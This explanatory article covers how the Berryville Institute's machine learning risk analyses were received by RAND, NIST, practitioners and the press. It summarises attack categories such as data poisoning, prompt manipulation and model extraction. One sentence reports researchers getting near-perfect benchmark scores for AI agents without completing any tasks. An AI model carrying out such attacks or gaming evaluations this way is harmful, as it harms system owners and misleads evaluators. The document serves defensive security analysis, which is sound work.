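# How Gary McGraw's machine learning security work has been received and used

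## What did McGraw and the Berryville Institute publish?

Gary McGraw is a computer scientist who helped found software security, the study of how to build programs that withstand attack. He spent 21 years at the security company Cigital, according to the *Science* page of his website. In 2001 he and John Viega published the book *Building Secure Software*. His guiding principle is "building security in," which means that engineers should deal with security while they design a system, because a team that waits for hackers to break the finished product will keep patching holes and never fix the design.

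In January 2019 McGraw co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small non-profit group in Virginia, to apply that principle to machine learning (ML), in which a computer learns a task from examples instead of following written instructions. He had studied AI at Indiana University under Douglas Hofstadter and published his first neural network paper in 1989. McGraw told Rik Farrow, who interviewed him for the computer systems research association USENIX, that after retiring he read new papers on deep neural networks and decided that the people behind them knew nothing about security. Harold Figueroa, Richie Bonett and Victor Shepardson wrote BIML's early papers with him. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the group money in 2020.

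### Risks and attacks

BIML's main tool is the architectural risk analysis, a review of a system's design, done before anyone attacks it, that lists what could go wrong. The analyst draws the system as a set of parts with information flowing between them and asks how each part could fail. The analyst then looks for problems that arise only when the parts work together and, where possible, suggests controls, or measures to reduce the risks.

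In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) distinguish risks from attacks. A risk is a weakness in the design, and an attack is a coordinated exploit of one or more risks that ends with a compromised system. For example, a company that trains a model on public web pages runs a risk even if nobody has tampered with them. Someone who plants false medical pages so that the model learns wrong diagnoses is carrying out an attack.

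McGraw and his co-authors count some failures as security problems even when there is no attacker. For example, a model that has merely memorized its training examples will fail on new ones, and they include this risk because they think no fragile system can be secure. McGraw therefore calls his field "machine learning security" and avoids the label "adversarial AI". The drawback of this broad definition is that BIML's lists mix security with ordinary engineering quality, discrimination and copyright.

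### The taxonomy and the article of 2019

BIML nevertheless began with attacks. BIML dates its attack taxonomy to May 2019 and describes it as covering attacks on learning algorithms, leaving aside the software frameworks and chips on which they run. McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, explained the scheme that August in the magazine *IEEE Computer*. They sort attacks by what the attacker does (manipulate the system's behavior, or extract secrets from it) and by the target (the input, the training data or the model), which gives six categories:

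- **Input manipulation:** a doctored input produces a wrong answer, as when a vision system takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Researchers have studied this kind far more than the others.
- **Training data manipulation, or poisoning:** the attacker corrupts the examples. Internet trolls did this to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which became a bigot.
- **Model manipulation:** the attacker publishes a model with hidden behavior and waits for others to adopt it. The authors knew of few examples in 2019.
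- **Input extraction:** the attacker works back from a public output to a private input, for instance from a recommended drug dose to details of a medical record.
- **Training data extraction:** the attacker recovers details of the examples from which the model learned.
- **Model extraction:** the attacker copies the model's behavior or its parameters.

The article also contains a hypothesis about representation, the way a model encodes what it has learned. Engineers usually test a model on examples from the same pool as its training data, so a good score doesn't guarantee good performance on inputs from elsewhere, which an attacker can seek out. McGraw and colleagues argued that engineers could make models safer by removing irrelevant variation from the input and flagging data that look unusual. This line of work has yielded less than the risk lists. About five years later, McGraw told Farrow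 that BIML had ideas about representation but nothing it was willing to stand behind.

### The 78 risks of 2020

In January 2020, BIML published the full risk analysis promised in the article. ML systems differ too much for one analysis to fit them all, so McGraw and colleagues analyzed a generic system with nine components, reasoning that any risk in it would almost certainly turn up in a specific system. They used Google's neural translation system to show how a real product maps onto these components. McGraw (2023) gave the number of risks per component in the slides for a talk, also titled *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*.

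| Component | In Google's translation system | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Google's own text collections, Wikipedia, news sites | 13 |
| Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences in two languages and cutting words into pieces | 8 |
| Datasets | The sentence pairs, split into training and test sets | 7 |
| Learning algorithm | An encoder network, an attention module and a decoder network | 11 |
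| Evaluation | Scoring translations until the results are consistent | 7 |
| Inputs | Sentences in the source language | 5 |
| Model | The trained network with its millions of parameters | 5 |
| Inference algorithm | The service known as Google Translate | 5 |
| Outputs | Sentences in the target language | 7 |
| System as a whole | Risks that arise between or across components | 10 |

BIML counts 78 risks and calls the list the BIML-78, but the list has 79 entries because two different risks of the inference algorithm are both numbered 3. More than a third of the risks are in the first three components, which all concern data. The authors hold that data matter more to security than the learning algorithm does.

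The first two risks in their top ten are adversarial examples (the doctored inputs of the taxonomy) and data poisoning. The third is the manipulation of systems that keep learning while in use, and the fourth is attacks that reach a product through the pretrained model it is built on. Data confidentiality is fifth, since a model trained on secrets carries traces of them, and the trustworthiness of data sources is sixth. The last four are results that nobody can reproduce, overfitting (memorizing training examples), distortions introduced when engineers encode the data, and tampering with the output on its way to the user. The ranking is the authors' judgment, and they give no figures for how often each risk leads to harm or what that harm costs.

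The second part of the analysis applies ten design principles, which Viega and McGraw had adapted for software in 2001 from the work of Saltzer and Schroeder:

1. Secure the weakest link.
2. Practice defense in depth.
3. Fail securely.
4. Follow the principle of least privilege.
5. Compartmentalize.
6. Keep it simple.
7. Promote privacy.
8. Remember that hiding secrets is hard.
9. Be reluctant to trust.
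10. Use your community resources.

The authors warn that these can conflict, and the third shows how hard they are to apply. A classifier that reports a confidence score with each answer is easier to use properly, but an attacker can use the score to work out how to fool it.

The entry on feedback loops illustrates what an engineer gets from the list. "Looping", the eighth risk under raw data, occurs when a model's output ends up in the data from which it later learns. The example is Google Translate, whose early translations reportedly became part of its own training text. This is described as a rumor in the entry on the risk but as fact in the control one page later. The control is to look for loops in the data and avoid them, with a warning that they can form unnoticed when a system learns from public sources and its output is also public. The same risk appears again under inputs and outputs,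 with no control in either place. Data poisoning is second in the top ten but has no control of its own anywhere in the list, so the engineer must fall back on general advice such as protecting data sources and checking for outliers.

### Language models and the case for regulation

On January 24, 2024, BIML released *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, written in part by Katie McMahon, a former vice president of the music-recognition company Shazam. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting the next word. According to the paper's summary, reproduced by the blogger jmason (2024), it lists 81 risks, adapted from the earlier list, and again includes a top ten. Looping, which missed the top ten in 2020, ranked first under the name "recursive pollution".

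Recursive pollution is the earlier feedback loop at the scale of the internet. Models make confident errors, people put the output online, and vendors scrape it to train the next generation. McGraw often compares this to a guitar feeding back through an amplifier. In a Q&A with the security news site Decipher, he also explained that training favors the common middle of a distribution and cuts off the tails, so each round loses more of the unusual material, such as the points on which medical experts disagree. The 2020 control, which was to look for loops in the training data, is of little use here to most companies, because a firm that rents a model from OpenAI or Google never sees that data.

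McGraw explained several more of the ten to Farrow. Data debt means that training sets have grown too big for anyone to check, so their errors stay in. Improper use means using a word predictor for jobs such as medicine, where McGraw thinks it is the wrong tool. Prompt manipulation means wording a request so that a model breaks its rules. Data ownership was already a matter for the courts. Poisoned data and encoding problems carry over from 2020.

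The bigger change is that most companies can now act on only part of the list, because they build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that someone else has trained. The 2020 analysis was written for engineers who could examine all nine components. McGraw told Decipher that four of the nine had since gone into a black box. The model's vendor has already chosen the training data, divided it up and decided when training was finished. BIML counts 23 of the 81 risks as black-box risks, meaning they lie inside the foundation model, where its users cannot see or manage them.

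BIML's call for regulation follows from that number. Buyers have no useful metrics for comparing foundation models and no way to look inside them. They also can't build their own, because McGraw put the cost at over $100 million and the companies with the largest collections of data have stopped sharing them, which he calls "data feudalism". That leaves governments to make vendors disclose what is in their models. In its press release, which ran as Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), BIML asks for rules on foundation models first and on their downstream uses afterwards. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) quotes the authors as writing that to control use without controlling design "is folly". McGraw told Farrow that the report has a suggestion for regulators on each of the 23 risks,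 and he compared the aim to a food label, with vendors listing what went into the model and how they fine-tuned it. He rejected the alternative of hiring people to attack a finished model, and in Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* he called the belief that such testers could solve the problem the dumbest thing he had ever heard.

A list of ingredients might achieve less than this argument requires. McGraw conceded to Farrow that knowing where the data came from would not explain how a model works. According to TechTarget, he also finds the risks in open-source models, so publishing a model does not remove them by itself. Data debt, which BIML calls one of the two biggest risks, is the problem that nobody can check training sets of this size, and a regulator with a complete list would face it too. Disclosure would still let a buyer avoid a model trained on, say,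 the message board 4chan, which is McGraw's own example of a terrible ingredient.

### Measuring security, 2026

BIML appears not to have published a comparably substantial report in 2025. By spring 2026, McGraw had revived the *Silver Bullet Security Podcast*, a show on software security that he hosted from 2006 to 2018. He now describes its subject as machine learning security. BIML announced episodes 154 to 156 between March and May 2026, with the security specialists Gadi Evron, Giovanni Vigna and Phil Venables as guests.

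BIML published *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) on May 13. The report criticizes benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to score AI systems. BIML argues that benchmarks leak into training data once they are public and that they measure narrow performance. It cites UC Berkeley researchers who got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing any tasks. BIML also argues that even a score earned without cheating would not show how secure a model is, since a model that is good at security work may itself be easy to attack. McGraw had made the same point to Fortune (2026) three weeks earlier, and it goes back to 2020, when BIML distinguished the "security of ML" from "ML for security". The report is free under a Creative Commons license, and McGraw notes in a post carried by PulseAugur's *BIML releases free report on AI security* that readers no longer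 have to register for it.

BIML's proposed remedy has also shifted. The summary it sent to subscribers does not mention regulation. It compares AI security now to software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on break-in tests and one common type of bug. BIML recalls that software security then moved on to reading code, then to analyzing designs, and finally to measuring what companies do. Companies are measured with the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which Cigital first released in 2009, while McGraw was there, and whose ninth edition drew on the practices of 120 security programs. BIML recommends cleaner training data and good assurance processes of this kind. However, a process standard records only what a firm does, and a firm could follow all of it and still ship an insecure model. BIML accepts that no process will produce a security meter, but says the approach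 that worked for software will "probably" work for AI.

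## Which standards bodies, institutes and companies use it?

The most substantial documented use of BIML's work is in a security guide from RAND, a US non-profit policy research institute. RAND built on BIML's oldest publication, the 2019 attack taxonomy, and did not use the risk lists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, refer readers to the risk lists only as further reading.

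### RAND's guide

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) advises developers, security specialists and policy staff on protecting AI systems of any type. RAND published the peer-reviewed guide in February 2026, along with a tool that recommends safeguards based on a user's answers about their system.

RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), a chapter of the guide, applies BIML's taxonomy "as a foundation for organizing adversarial threats." It covers BIML's six kinds of attack but renames a few of them. Model manipulation, for example, becomes model tampering. The chapter also names four other frameworks as references, including NIST's and a catalog of attack techniques from the research organization MITRE.

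BIML devised the scheme for machine learning in general, and RAND says it fits models that process language, images, genomes, chemical structures, audio or sensor data. Input manipulation, for instance, could mean a carefully worded prompt to a chatbot, a printed patch that fools a camera or a corrupted signal to a robot. In each case, somebody feeds the model a bad input. The scheme is older than ChatGPT, but RAND could still use it, probably because BIML's two sorting criteria, the attacker's action and its target, don't depend much on current technology.

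The scheme is less useful for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by running programs or sending messages. BIML classified attacks on learning algorithms, so the scheme has no category for an agent with more access rights than it needs. RAND doesn't present the six categories as exhaustive, and its list of key sources includes five works on agents, none of them by BIML.

### How RAND scores an attack

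RAND adds two scores to each attack category in BIML's taxonomy, one for how hard the attack is and one for how much damage it does if it succeeds. The taxonomy alone doesn't show which attacks should worry a company most. The scale has three grades, but RAND also uses ranges such as "moderate-high" because attacks within a category vary.

| Grade | Difficulty | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Little skill or money; tools and data easy to get | No exposed data or change in the model's behavior; minimal effect on users; no regulatory or business risk |
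| Moderate | Technical expertise, many queries or much computing power, some knowledge of the model; defenses may be present | Some exposed data, limited misbehavior, loss of trust, possible damage to reputation or new compliance duties |
| High | Advanced skills, deep access to the model, specialized tools, and a way around strong defenses | Exposed personal or sensitive data, lasting or targeted misuse, broken regulations, loss of control, or an opening for further attacks |

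RAND's *Model Extraction* shows how the scoring works. In this attack, someone sends a model thousands of queries and uses the queries and answers to train a copy at a fraction of the original cost. RAND rates the difficulty as low-moderate. The attack is fairly easy if the owner doesn't control access or limit queries. It is harder when the outputs are complex, as with a model that controls a machine, but remains feasible.

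RAND rates the consequence of model theft as high. It cites lost intellectual property, lost revenue and harm to the owner's reputation, and says the thief can look for weaknesses in the copy before attacking the original. This last point best fits RAND's definition of a high consequence because it enables further attacks. Damage to reputation alone would only be moderate on RAND's scale.

The scores for input extraction, in which an attacker infers what a user gave the model, are harder to follow. RAND's *Input Extraction* rates both the difficulty and the consequences as moderate-high. The only reason it gives for the difficulty score is that attackers can work with or without access to the model's internals. The consequences include the exposure of health information protected by US law, which would be high under RAND's definition. However, an attacker may recover only an approximation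 of the input, which could account for the lower end of the range.

RAND also blurs the distinction between BIML's separate categories for attacks on user inputs and attacks on training data. It defines input extraction as an attack on what users submit while a model is running, but lists the discovery that a person's data was in a dataset as one of the consequences. The difference matters to a company choosing defenses, because deleting users' queries doesn't hide the examples the model learned from.

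These scores are expert judgments, and for these two categories RAND gives reasons but no measured success rates. Each score also covers a whole category, although RAND's explanation of model extraction shows that the difficulty depends on the owner's safeguards, so a company would have to adjust the scores for its own system. Still, a rough score with a reason is more than BIML offered, and it gives a security team a starting point.

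### What RAND did not take from BIML

RAND's *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading* has almost fifty entries. The only one by BIML is the attack taxonomy, which RAND calls "foundational." The list omits both the BIML-78 and the LLM risk analysis.

RAND shares McGraw's view that security starts with design, and it matches its safeguards to the stages of a system's life. But the works it lists on secure design come from others, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Cloud Security Alliance and Microsoft. RAND therefore uses BIML's work to describe attacks, which BIML treats as secondary to the design risks behind them.

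The chapter's list of six kinds of attack also leaves out risks that need no attacker, such as recursive pollution, which BIML ranked first in 2024, and data debt.

### NIST's reading lists

NIST, the US government agency that develops technical standards, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The accompanying Playbook suggests actions and reading for each of the framework's goals. At least two of its reading lists include the BIML Interactive Machine Learning Risk Framework of 2022, a web version of the BIML-78.

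One list is for Measure 2.7, the goal of evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience. BIML's framework is one of six references in the copy of that list on a compliance website, myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*. The other list is in NIST's *Manage*, under the goal of keeping a system valuable once it is in use. The framework is one of nine resources on security and resilience there, most of them research papers or government guidance.

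NIST does not, in either place, ask for the kind of analysis that BIML recommends. Its advice under Measure 2.7 leans toward the approach that McGraw criticizes. The first four of the ten suggested actions involve red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and none of the ten calls for a component-by-component review of the design. NIST also suggests tracking figures such as how long an attacker needs to get past a defense.

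McGraw and NIST disagree less than his language about red-teaming suggests. NIST doesn't claim that testing is enough, and it also recommends authentication, query limits and security audits of outside suppliers. The time needed to get past one defense is also a narrower measure than the general "security meter" that BIML says doesn't exist. Still, removing BIML from NIST's reading list wouldn't change any of the ten actions.

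NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and it advises organizations to use these, or the resources they have, to decide which risks to treat first. A company following this advice could use the BIML-78 to find risks, but it would need its own estimates of likelihood and harm to rank them. RAND's scores come closer to what NIST recommends, but they use difficulty in place of likelihood, which is an imperfect substitute because an easy attack may still be rare if nobody gains much from it.

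NIST's guidance on pretrained models, which one organization trains and another adapts, addresses risks similar to the black-box risks that concern BIML. NIST warns that poor documentation makes it harder to work out why such a model failed. It tells organizations that use these models to monitor them and to stop using any whose risks are too great. BIML called for regulation of the vendors instead. NIST doesn't cite BIML on this point, and the list under Measure 2.7 omits BIML's LLM risk analysis, though it includes another work from 2024.

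The entries may not last in their present form. NIST is revising the framework and says it will update the Playbook afterwards.

NIST (2025) also has its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defenses against them, which aims to give other standards a common language. Its key terms include evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse, so it covers much of the same material as BIML in different words. NIST did not organize it around BIML's six categories. The bibliography has no entry under McGraw, but NIST may still cite BIML's attack taxonomy, whose first author is Shepardson.

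RAND used BIML's taxonomy in its guide and left NIST's out of its key sources, even though NIST's was already available, had a government agency behind it and gave more detail on defenses. RAND probably chose BIML's for its simplicity, since its six categories are easy to explain to policy staff as well as engineers.

### The AI Alliance and OWASP

The AI Alliance recommends BIML's LLM risk analysis in a user guide on AI risks. The guide explains how an organization can find countermeasures in NIST's catalog by matching its own list of risks to the generative AI risks NIST has identified. It then refers readers, in one sentence, to BIML's report for a "complementary assessment" and calls the report comprehensive.

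Matching BIML's risks to NIST's in this way would be a more substantial use. Linking the risks to a catalog of countermeasures could fill gaps in BIML's 2020 list, such as the missing control for data poisoning, and would show which of BIML's risks NIST offers no countermeasure for.

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, also lists BIML in the references of its AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security. Like the entries in NIST's Playbook, this listing is a suggestion for further reading.

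### McGraw's own claims

McGraw has said that IriusRisk also applied the work in its threat modeling tool, which helps companies work out what can go wrong with a system and what to do about it. By his account, the work was used at Google and in US Air Force research solicitations, which invite proposals for funding. He has an interest in all three claims, and his word alone doesn't confirm any of them.

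If the IriusRisk claim is right, it may matter more than any of the citations, because the tool would show engineers BIML's risks while they design a system, which is what McGraw wants. One way to check the claim is to see whether IriusRisk credits BIML for particular risks in its product.

The Google claim is the vaguest of the three. "Used at Google" could mean that one team read the paper or that the company changed how it reviews its models. BIML used Google's translation system as its worked example in 2020, but that isn't evidence that Google used BIML's analysis.

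An Air Force solicitation would be the easiest evidence to check, because readers could see whether it names BIML. It would show that an official thought the problem worth paying researchers to study, but not whether the Air Force then built any system differently.

### What a citation can show

RAND's chapter relies on McGraw's work for its categories. NIST also cites the work, but its advice would be the same without it.

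Even RAND relied on BIML only in part. Other researchers had discovered most of the attacks that BIML classified, and RAND wrote its own scores and safeguards. RAND could have used NIST's taxonomy instead, with some rewriting. The guide also doesn't show whether any company that followed it became more secure.

Work can also be influenced by McGraw's without citing it, which makes similarities hard to interpret. In July 2026, RAND published a second report, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, by four researchers who did not write the guide. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) went "beyond attack taxonomies" and examined generative AI systems component by component, from the training data to the interface. They found 31 classes of vulnerability and judged that training data carried the greatest risk. They also concluded that many of these weaknesses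 come from the design and can't be fully patched, and recommended assessing each component during development.

This is very close to McGraw's argument, but RAND's summary of the report doesn't mention BIML. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because security engineers were reviewing designs by component long before BIML existed, and training data is an obvious place to look for problems. If the team reached these conclusions independently, the conclusions support BIML's method but don't show that BIML influenced anyone.

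## What have security practitioners praised and criticised?

Security practitioners have praised BIML's risk lists for their coverage and structure, but Adam Shostack, who examined them most closely, found them hard to use. Shostack, a consultant who wrote a well-known textbook on threat modeling, reviewed the 2020 risk analysis in February of that year in *Threat Model Thursday*, a post on Shostack + Friends Blog. Most other comments are only a sentence or two long, and much of the press coverage consists of McGraw's own words.

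Shostack had discussed terminology with McGraw and saw little value in fighting over whether to call the work architectural risk analysis or threat modeling. He also agrees with McGraw that security work should start early in a project, so his review only addresses how well BIML carried out that idea.

### What Shostack liked

Shostack called the analysis an important step toward "systematic, structured, and comprehensive security analysis" of ML systems. He found that it follows the four questions he uses for threat modeling: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? BIML answers the first with its diagram of nine components, the second with its risks and the third with its controls, but he noted that the controls don't extend to the system as a whole. He did not discuss the fourth question.

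Shostack also pointed out that BIML ties its threats to parts of the design, which he called somewhat unusual. His review of Microsoft's guidance on ML threats a month earlier, in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), shows why this helps. Microsoft described an attack in which someone adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal, and it said the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and found that the attacker would need write permission to put the altered image back into the store of clinical images. BIML lists doctored inputs under its "inputs" component, so an engineer using the diagram has a reason to ask who can reach the input.

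### Overlapping entries

Shostack's first objection was that he couldn't tell some risks apart, such as "data confidentiality" and "storage", both under raw data. He expected confidentiality to include storage, and storage to include both secrecy and protection against tampering. The table shows what McGraw and colleagues wrote under each name and under "trustworthiness", the entry between them. The hospital examples are illustrations.

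| Entry | What the text covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Data confidentiality | A model trained on secrets retains parts of them, and attackers can extract them through normal use | Someone questions a hospital's model and recovers patient details |
| Trustworthiness | Unsuitable or unreliable sources; tampering and poisoning; inputs that drift or disappear | Someone plants false medical pages on a site from which the model learns |
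| Storage | Who has access to the data pool, and why; what happens when an attacker controls the sources | Someone breaks into the hospital's database and alters the records |

Shostack's complaint that entries overlap is fair, but the two he chose, data confidentiality and storage, overlap less than their names suggest. Data confidentiality is about secrets leaking out of a trained model, while storage is mostly about who can access the data beforehand. A hospital could secure its database perfectly and still leak patient details through the model. Storage and trustworthiness overlap more, since both cover what happens when an attacker tampers with the data sources.

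He also felt the list was redundant because many risks recur, such as an attacker tampering with inputs. As a rough measure of this repetition, the top ten risks correspond to 16 entries in the full list, because online manipulation, transfer learning attacks and encoding integrity each cover three.

Some repetition is useful because McGraw and colleagues expected people to use the list partly as a reference, and an engineer who works only on datasets should find the relevant risks under datasets. BIML attached risks to the components in its diagram but not to the arrows between them, which represent the flow of information. Shostack thought that analyzing the arrows as well would have reduced the overlap but made the redundancy worse.

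### Mixed categories and odd names

Shostack objected that the list mixes things attackers could do (text encoding), things that could go wrong (storage) and the effects of things going wrong (legal risks).

Text encoding doesn't fit his description well. BIML's entry covers a system that expects ASCII, an old standard for storing characters, but receives Unicode, its modern successor, which could easily happen by accident. The legal entry is a better example because it describes consequences: copyrighted or illegal material ends up in a dataset, or a company has to delete someone's data from a model that has already learned from them.

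BIML deliberately mixes attacks and accidents, which McGraw and colleagues call "both equally valid", but it does not label each entry as one or the other. A team needs to know which it is dealing with, because it would assess an attack by who might carry it out and what access they would need, and a design flaw by how often it causes trouble by itself. Labels would have met most of this objection.

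The names also puzzled Shostack. BIML files tampering with input data under "trustworthiness", and its "encoding integrity" seemed to him to be about choosing data. BIML's text supports his reading. Under raw data, encoding integrity concerns whether the data represent the problem, and the example is facial recognition that turns out racist because of a poorly designed dataset. In the top ten, the same name refers to what engineers do to data after collecting them, such as filtering and converting. Using one name for both is unhelpful because a biased collection of photos and a faulty conversion of good photos need different fixes.

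The term "encoding integrity" also appears in the 2024 report, where it confused another reader. Farrow told McGraw that he had "an issue understanding" it. McGraw replied that it had to do with tokenization, which cuts text into pieces, and embedding, which turns the pieces into numbers, and added that LLMs do the encoding themselves. When McGraw said the authors had tried to make the report "graspable by normals", Farrow replied that, as an editor, he would have asked for an explanation of "auto-associative predictive generators", BIML's phrase for LLMs.

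### Three lists or one?

Shostack counted three lists: a top ten, 78 specific risks and ten system-wide risks. He asked BIML to name them and explain how they related, and joked that one of the lists of ten should go to eleven to avoid confusion. He later added a correction and an apology, because BIML does take the top ten from the 78 and tags each item to show this.

The correction could also have stated that the ten system-wide risks are among the 78, as the counts in McGraw's slides show. BIML therefore has one list, which includes two groups of ten.

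Other readers have misunderstood the lists. Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* describes all 78 risks as spread "across all individual components". In *STRIDE-AI*, a paper on threat modeling for ML, Mauri and Damiani write that BIML organizes the 78 into a top ten, as if the ten covered everything. These mistakes support Shostack's point that the document's structure is unclear, even though he was wrong about the top ten.

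### An analysis or a tool?

Shostack concluded that the work is "more usefully viewed as an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". A tool would help other people find problems in their own systems, not just report what BIML found. He thought the core of BIML's work could become a tool, but he wanted to know when and how a team should use the long list. He asked whether BIML had in mind a series of meetings at which senior engineers discuss the threats.

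McGraw and colleagues give a rough procedure. An engineer matches the parts of a real system to the nine components and then considers the risks under each. They admit the list of risks is "somewhat dauntingly large" but expect it to be useful in practice. They don't explain who should take part, how long the work should take or how a team can tell that it has finished.

Shostack compared the list with STRIDE, a method from Microsoft that prompts engineers with six kinds of threat:

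- **Spoofing:** pretending to be someone else.
- **Tampering:** changing data without permission.
- **Repudiation:** removing the evidence of an action in order to deny it.
- **Information disclosure:** exposing secrets.
- **Denial of service:** using up the resources a system needs to run.
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining more access than one should have.

A team asks which of the six categories of threat could occur at each point in its design. People can remember six categories but not 78 risks, and Shostack said BIML's list seemed more like a library than a checklist or a prompt. He joked that BIML needed its own card deck, since Elevation of Privilege, a card game for threat modeling, also has 78 threat cards.

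A library has an advantage, though, because STRIDE relies on what the team already knows. In his January post, Shostack wrote that he wouldn't expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover perturbation attacks, which use doctored inputs and which BIML ranks first, unless the analysts had special training. Such an attack is a form of tampering, but an engineer who has never heard of it is unlikely to think of it. A team could sensibly use STRIDE to organize the discussion and BIML's list to look up what can go wrong with ML.

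Mauri and Damiani built the kind of tool that Shostack wanted, but they started from STRIDE. They credit BIML with a "design-level view". Their own method is to define six security properties for ML, list the ways each kind of data can fail, and work out which property each failure breaks. Each property corresponds to one of the STRIDE threats. For instance, changing the labels on training examples breaks the data's integrity, so the threat is tampering. They applied the method to a European renewable energy company that uses ML to predict failures. The method gives a team clearer steps than BIML does, but the team still needs a good list of possible failures to begin with.

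Shostack called the faults he found "challenges, not fatal flaws" and said people could measure how usable the document is. BIML names three audiences: ML engineers, security practitioners and specialists in ML security. Shostack suspected that the document would work best for the specialists. BIML's members, who are specialists themselves, said they "mostly did this work for ourselves", which supports his suspicion. A simple test would be to give people from each group the same system design, let half of them use the list, and compare the problems they find. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

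### What BIML did afterwards

The clearest result of the review is the name "the BIML-78", which Shostack gave to BIML's list in February and BIML now uses on its results page. He also marked the list as version 1. In January, he had asked for threat models to have names and version numbers so that people could discuss them precisely.

The entries did not change right away. McGraw's slides from February 2021 still used the 2020 labels, including "data confidentiality". The 2024 report is clearer about the top ten, which its abstract describes as a subset of the 81 risks. BIML also says the report shows how to adapt the BIML-78 to a particular kind of system, which partly answers Shostack's question about use. But BIML still offers engineers "a baseline and a set of risks to consider", almost exactly what it offered in 2020, and they now have the 23 black-box risks to keep track of as well.

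McGraw appears not to have replied to the review in print, and there is no evidence that the review led to any of these changes except the name. The closest he came to a reply was telling Dark Reading that the 2020 analysis was about identifying and discussing risks, not so much about what to do about them, and that identifying them is "more than half the battle". This agrees with Shostack's description of the work as an analysis, but it won't satisfy a team that wants to know where to start.

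The work came up repeatedly in connection with Shostack. The notes to SE Radio's July 2020 interview, *Episode 416 Adam Shostack on Threat Modeling*, link to BIML as a "threat model guide". Four years later, the blogger jmason credited Shostack for pointing him to BIML's 2024 LLM risk analysis and called it "excellent as a baseline for security assessment of LLM-driven systems". That is the clearest independent praise of the report from a practitioner, but it is one sentence and gives no reasons. No practitioner seems to have reviewed that report, or BIML's 2026 report on benchmarks, in nearly as much detail as Shostack did in his post.

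### Press coverage

Reporters mostly let McGraw explain the work himself. In 2020, Dark Reading quoted only him, and The Security Ledger covered the report by interviewing him on its podcast. Dark Reading did add that most earlier work had tried to protect systems already in operation, whereas BIML addressed engineers at the design stage.

BIML promoted the 2024 report much more aggressively. In a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, it warned of threats to elections and democracy and said that some of the risks were "not previously revealed publicly". The report's abstract is more modest and describes an analysis guided by ML risks that BIML had already identified. McGraw also raised the election in a podcast interview with TechTarget. Ajao's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* includes his warning and his claim that companies only hide a foundation model's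 risks more deeply when they train it further. The article quotes no other expert.

National Law Review briefly recommended the 28-page report to chief information security officers, calling it "full of ideas". The same text appeared on a law firm's blog, Data Privacy and Security Insider, as *CISOs New Report Outlines Risks of LLMs* (2024), so the two pages represent one opinion. The text draws heavily on Dark Reading's article.

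Press coverage overstated one of BIML's claims. BIML's 2024 list includes 23 black-box risks, which make up 28% of its entries. Dark Reading reported that a lack of visibility was "the root cause of more than a quarter of risks posed by LLMs", and National Law Review repeated this as BIML's finding. But the 28% measures the share of entries, not how much harm they cause. A lack of visibility also isn't the root cause of all 23 risks, since poisoned training data would still be poisoned if everyone could see it.

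### Reactions to the call for regulation

Interviewers and reporters received BIML's call for regulation warmly. Decipher went furthest, calling AI regulation "an inevitability". Its article noted that the EU's AI Act would address some of the problems with foundation models, but that President Biden's executive order put little emphasis on private datasets. When McGraw compared disclosure to a food label, Farrow answered "Excellent". McGraw also made the argument to security researchers in a 2024 keynote at the NDSS Symposium, and its abstract described the 23 risks as "screaming out for regulation".

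Nobody quoted in this coverage disputed the proposal, but the reporters didn't quote any model vendors or opponents of regulation. The interviewers also left obvious questions unasked. Dennis Fisher of Decipher asked McGraw whether there was a way around recursive pollution. McGraw said developers could train models on data without errors, but that somebody would have to decide what was right and wrong, which would take philosophers and some arguments. Fisher moved on to data feudalism without asking whether a regulator should decide this.

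Dark Reading quoted two outside experts in 2024, though neither commented on BIML's report. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the security company Protect AI, said attackers have easier options than attacking a model. For example, they can look up a company's ML engineers on LinkedIn and trick them by posing as someone else. If he is right, a company worried about attackers may gain more from ordinary security measures than from knowing what is inside a foundation model. His argument doesn't apply to recursive pollution, which needs no attacker.

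The other expert was Apostol Vassilev of NIST. McGraw had criticized the agency to Farrow, saying it believes it can try the known attacks on a new system and declare it secure if they fail. Vassilev's comments to Dark Reading don't fit that description. He said that practically all existing defenses are "limited and incomplete", that malicious prompts can eventually get past any set of rules, and that he expects a cat-and-mouse game until researchers find better protections. The two men seem to differ mainly about the remedy, since Vassilev is waiting for better defenses and McGraw wants governments to regulate the vendors.

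## How have machine learning researchers treated it, and does it need attack experiments?

Researchers have cited BIML's lists and invited McGraw to speak, but none appears to have tested whether the lists are right. The most detailed academic response reprints the 2020 top ten and criticizes the analysis as too general. BIML's analyses contain no attack experiments, and McGraw argues that the field already focuses too much on attacks and too little on design.

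### Funding, talks and citations

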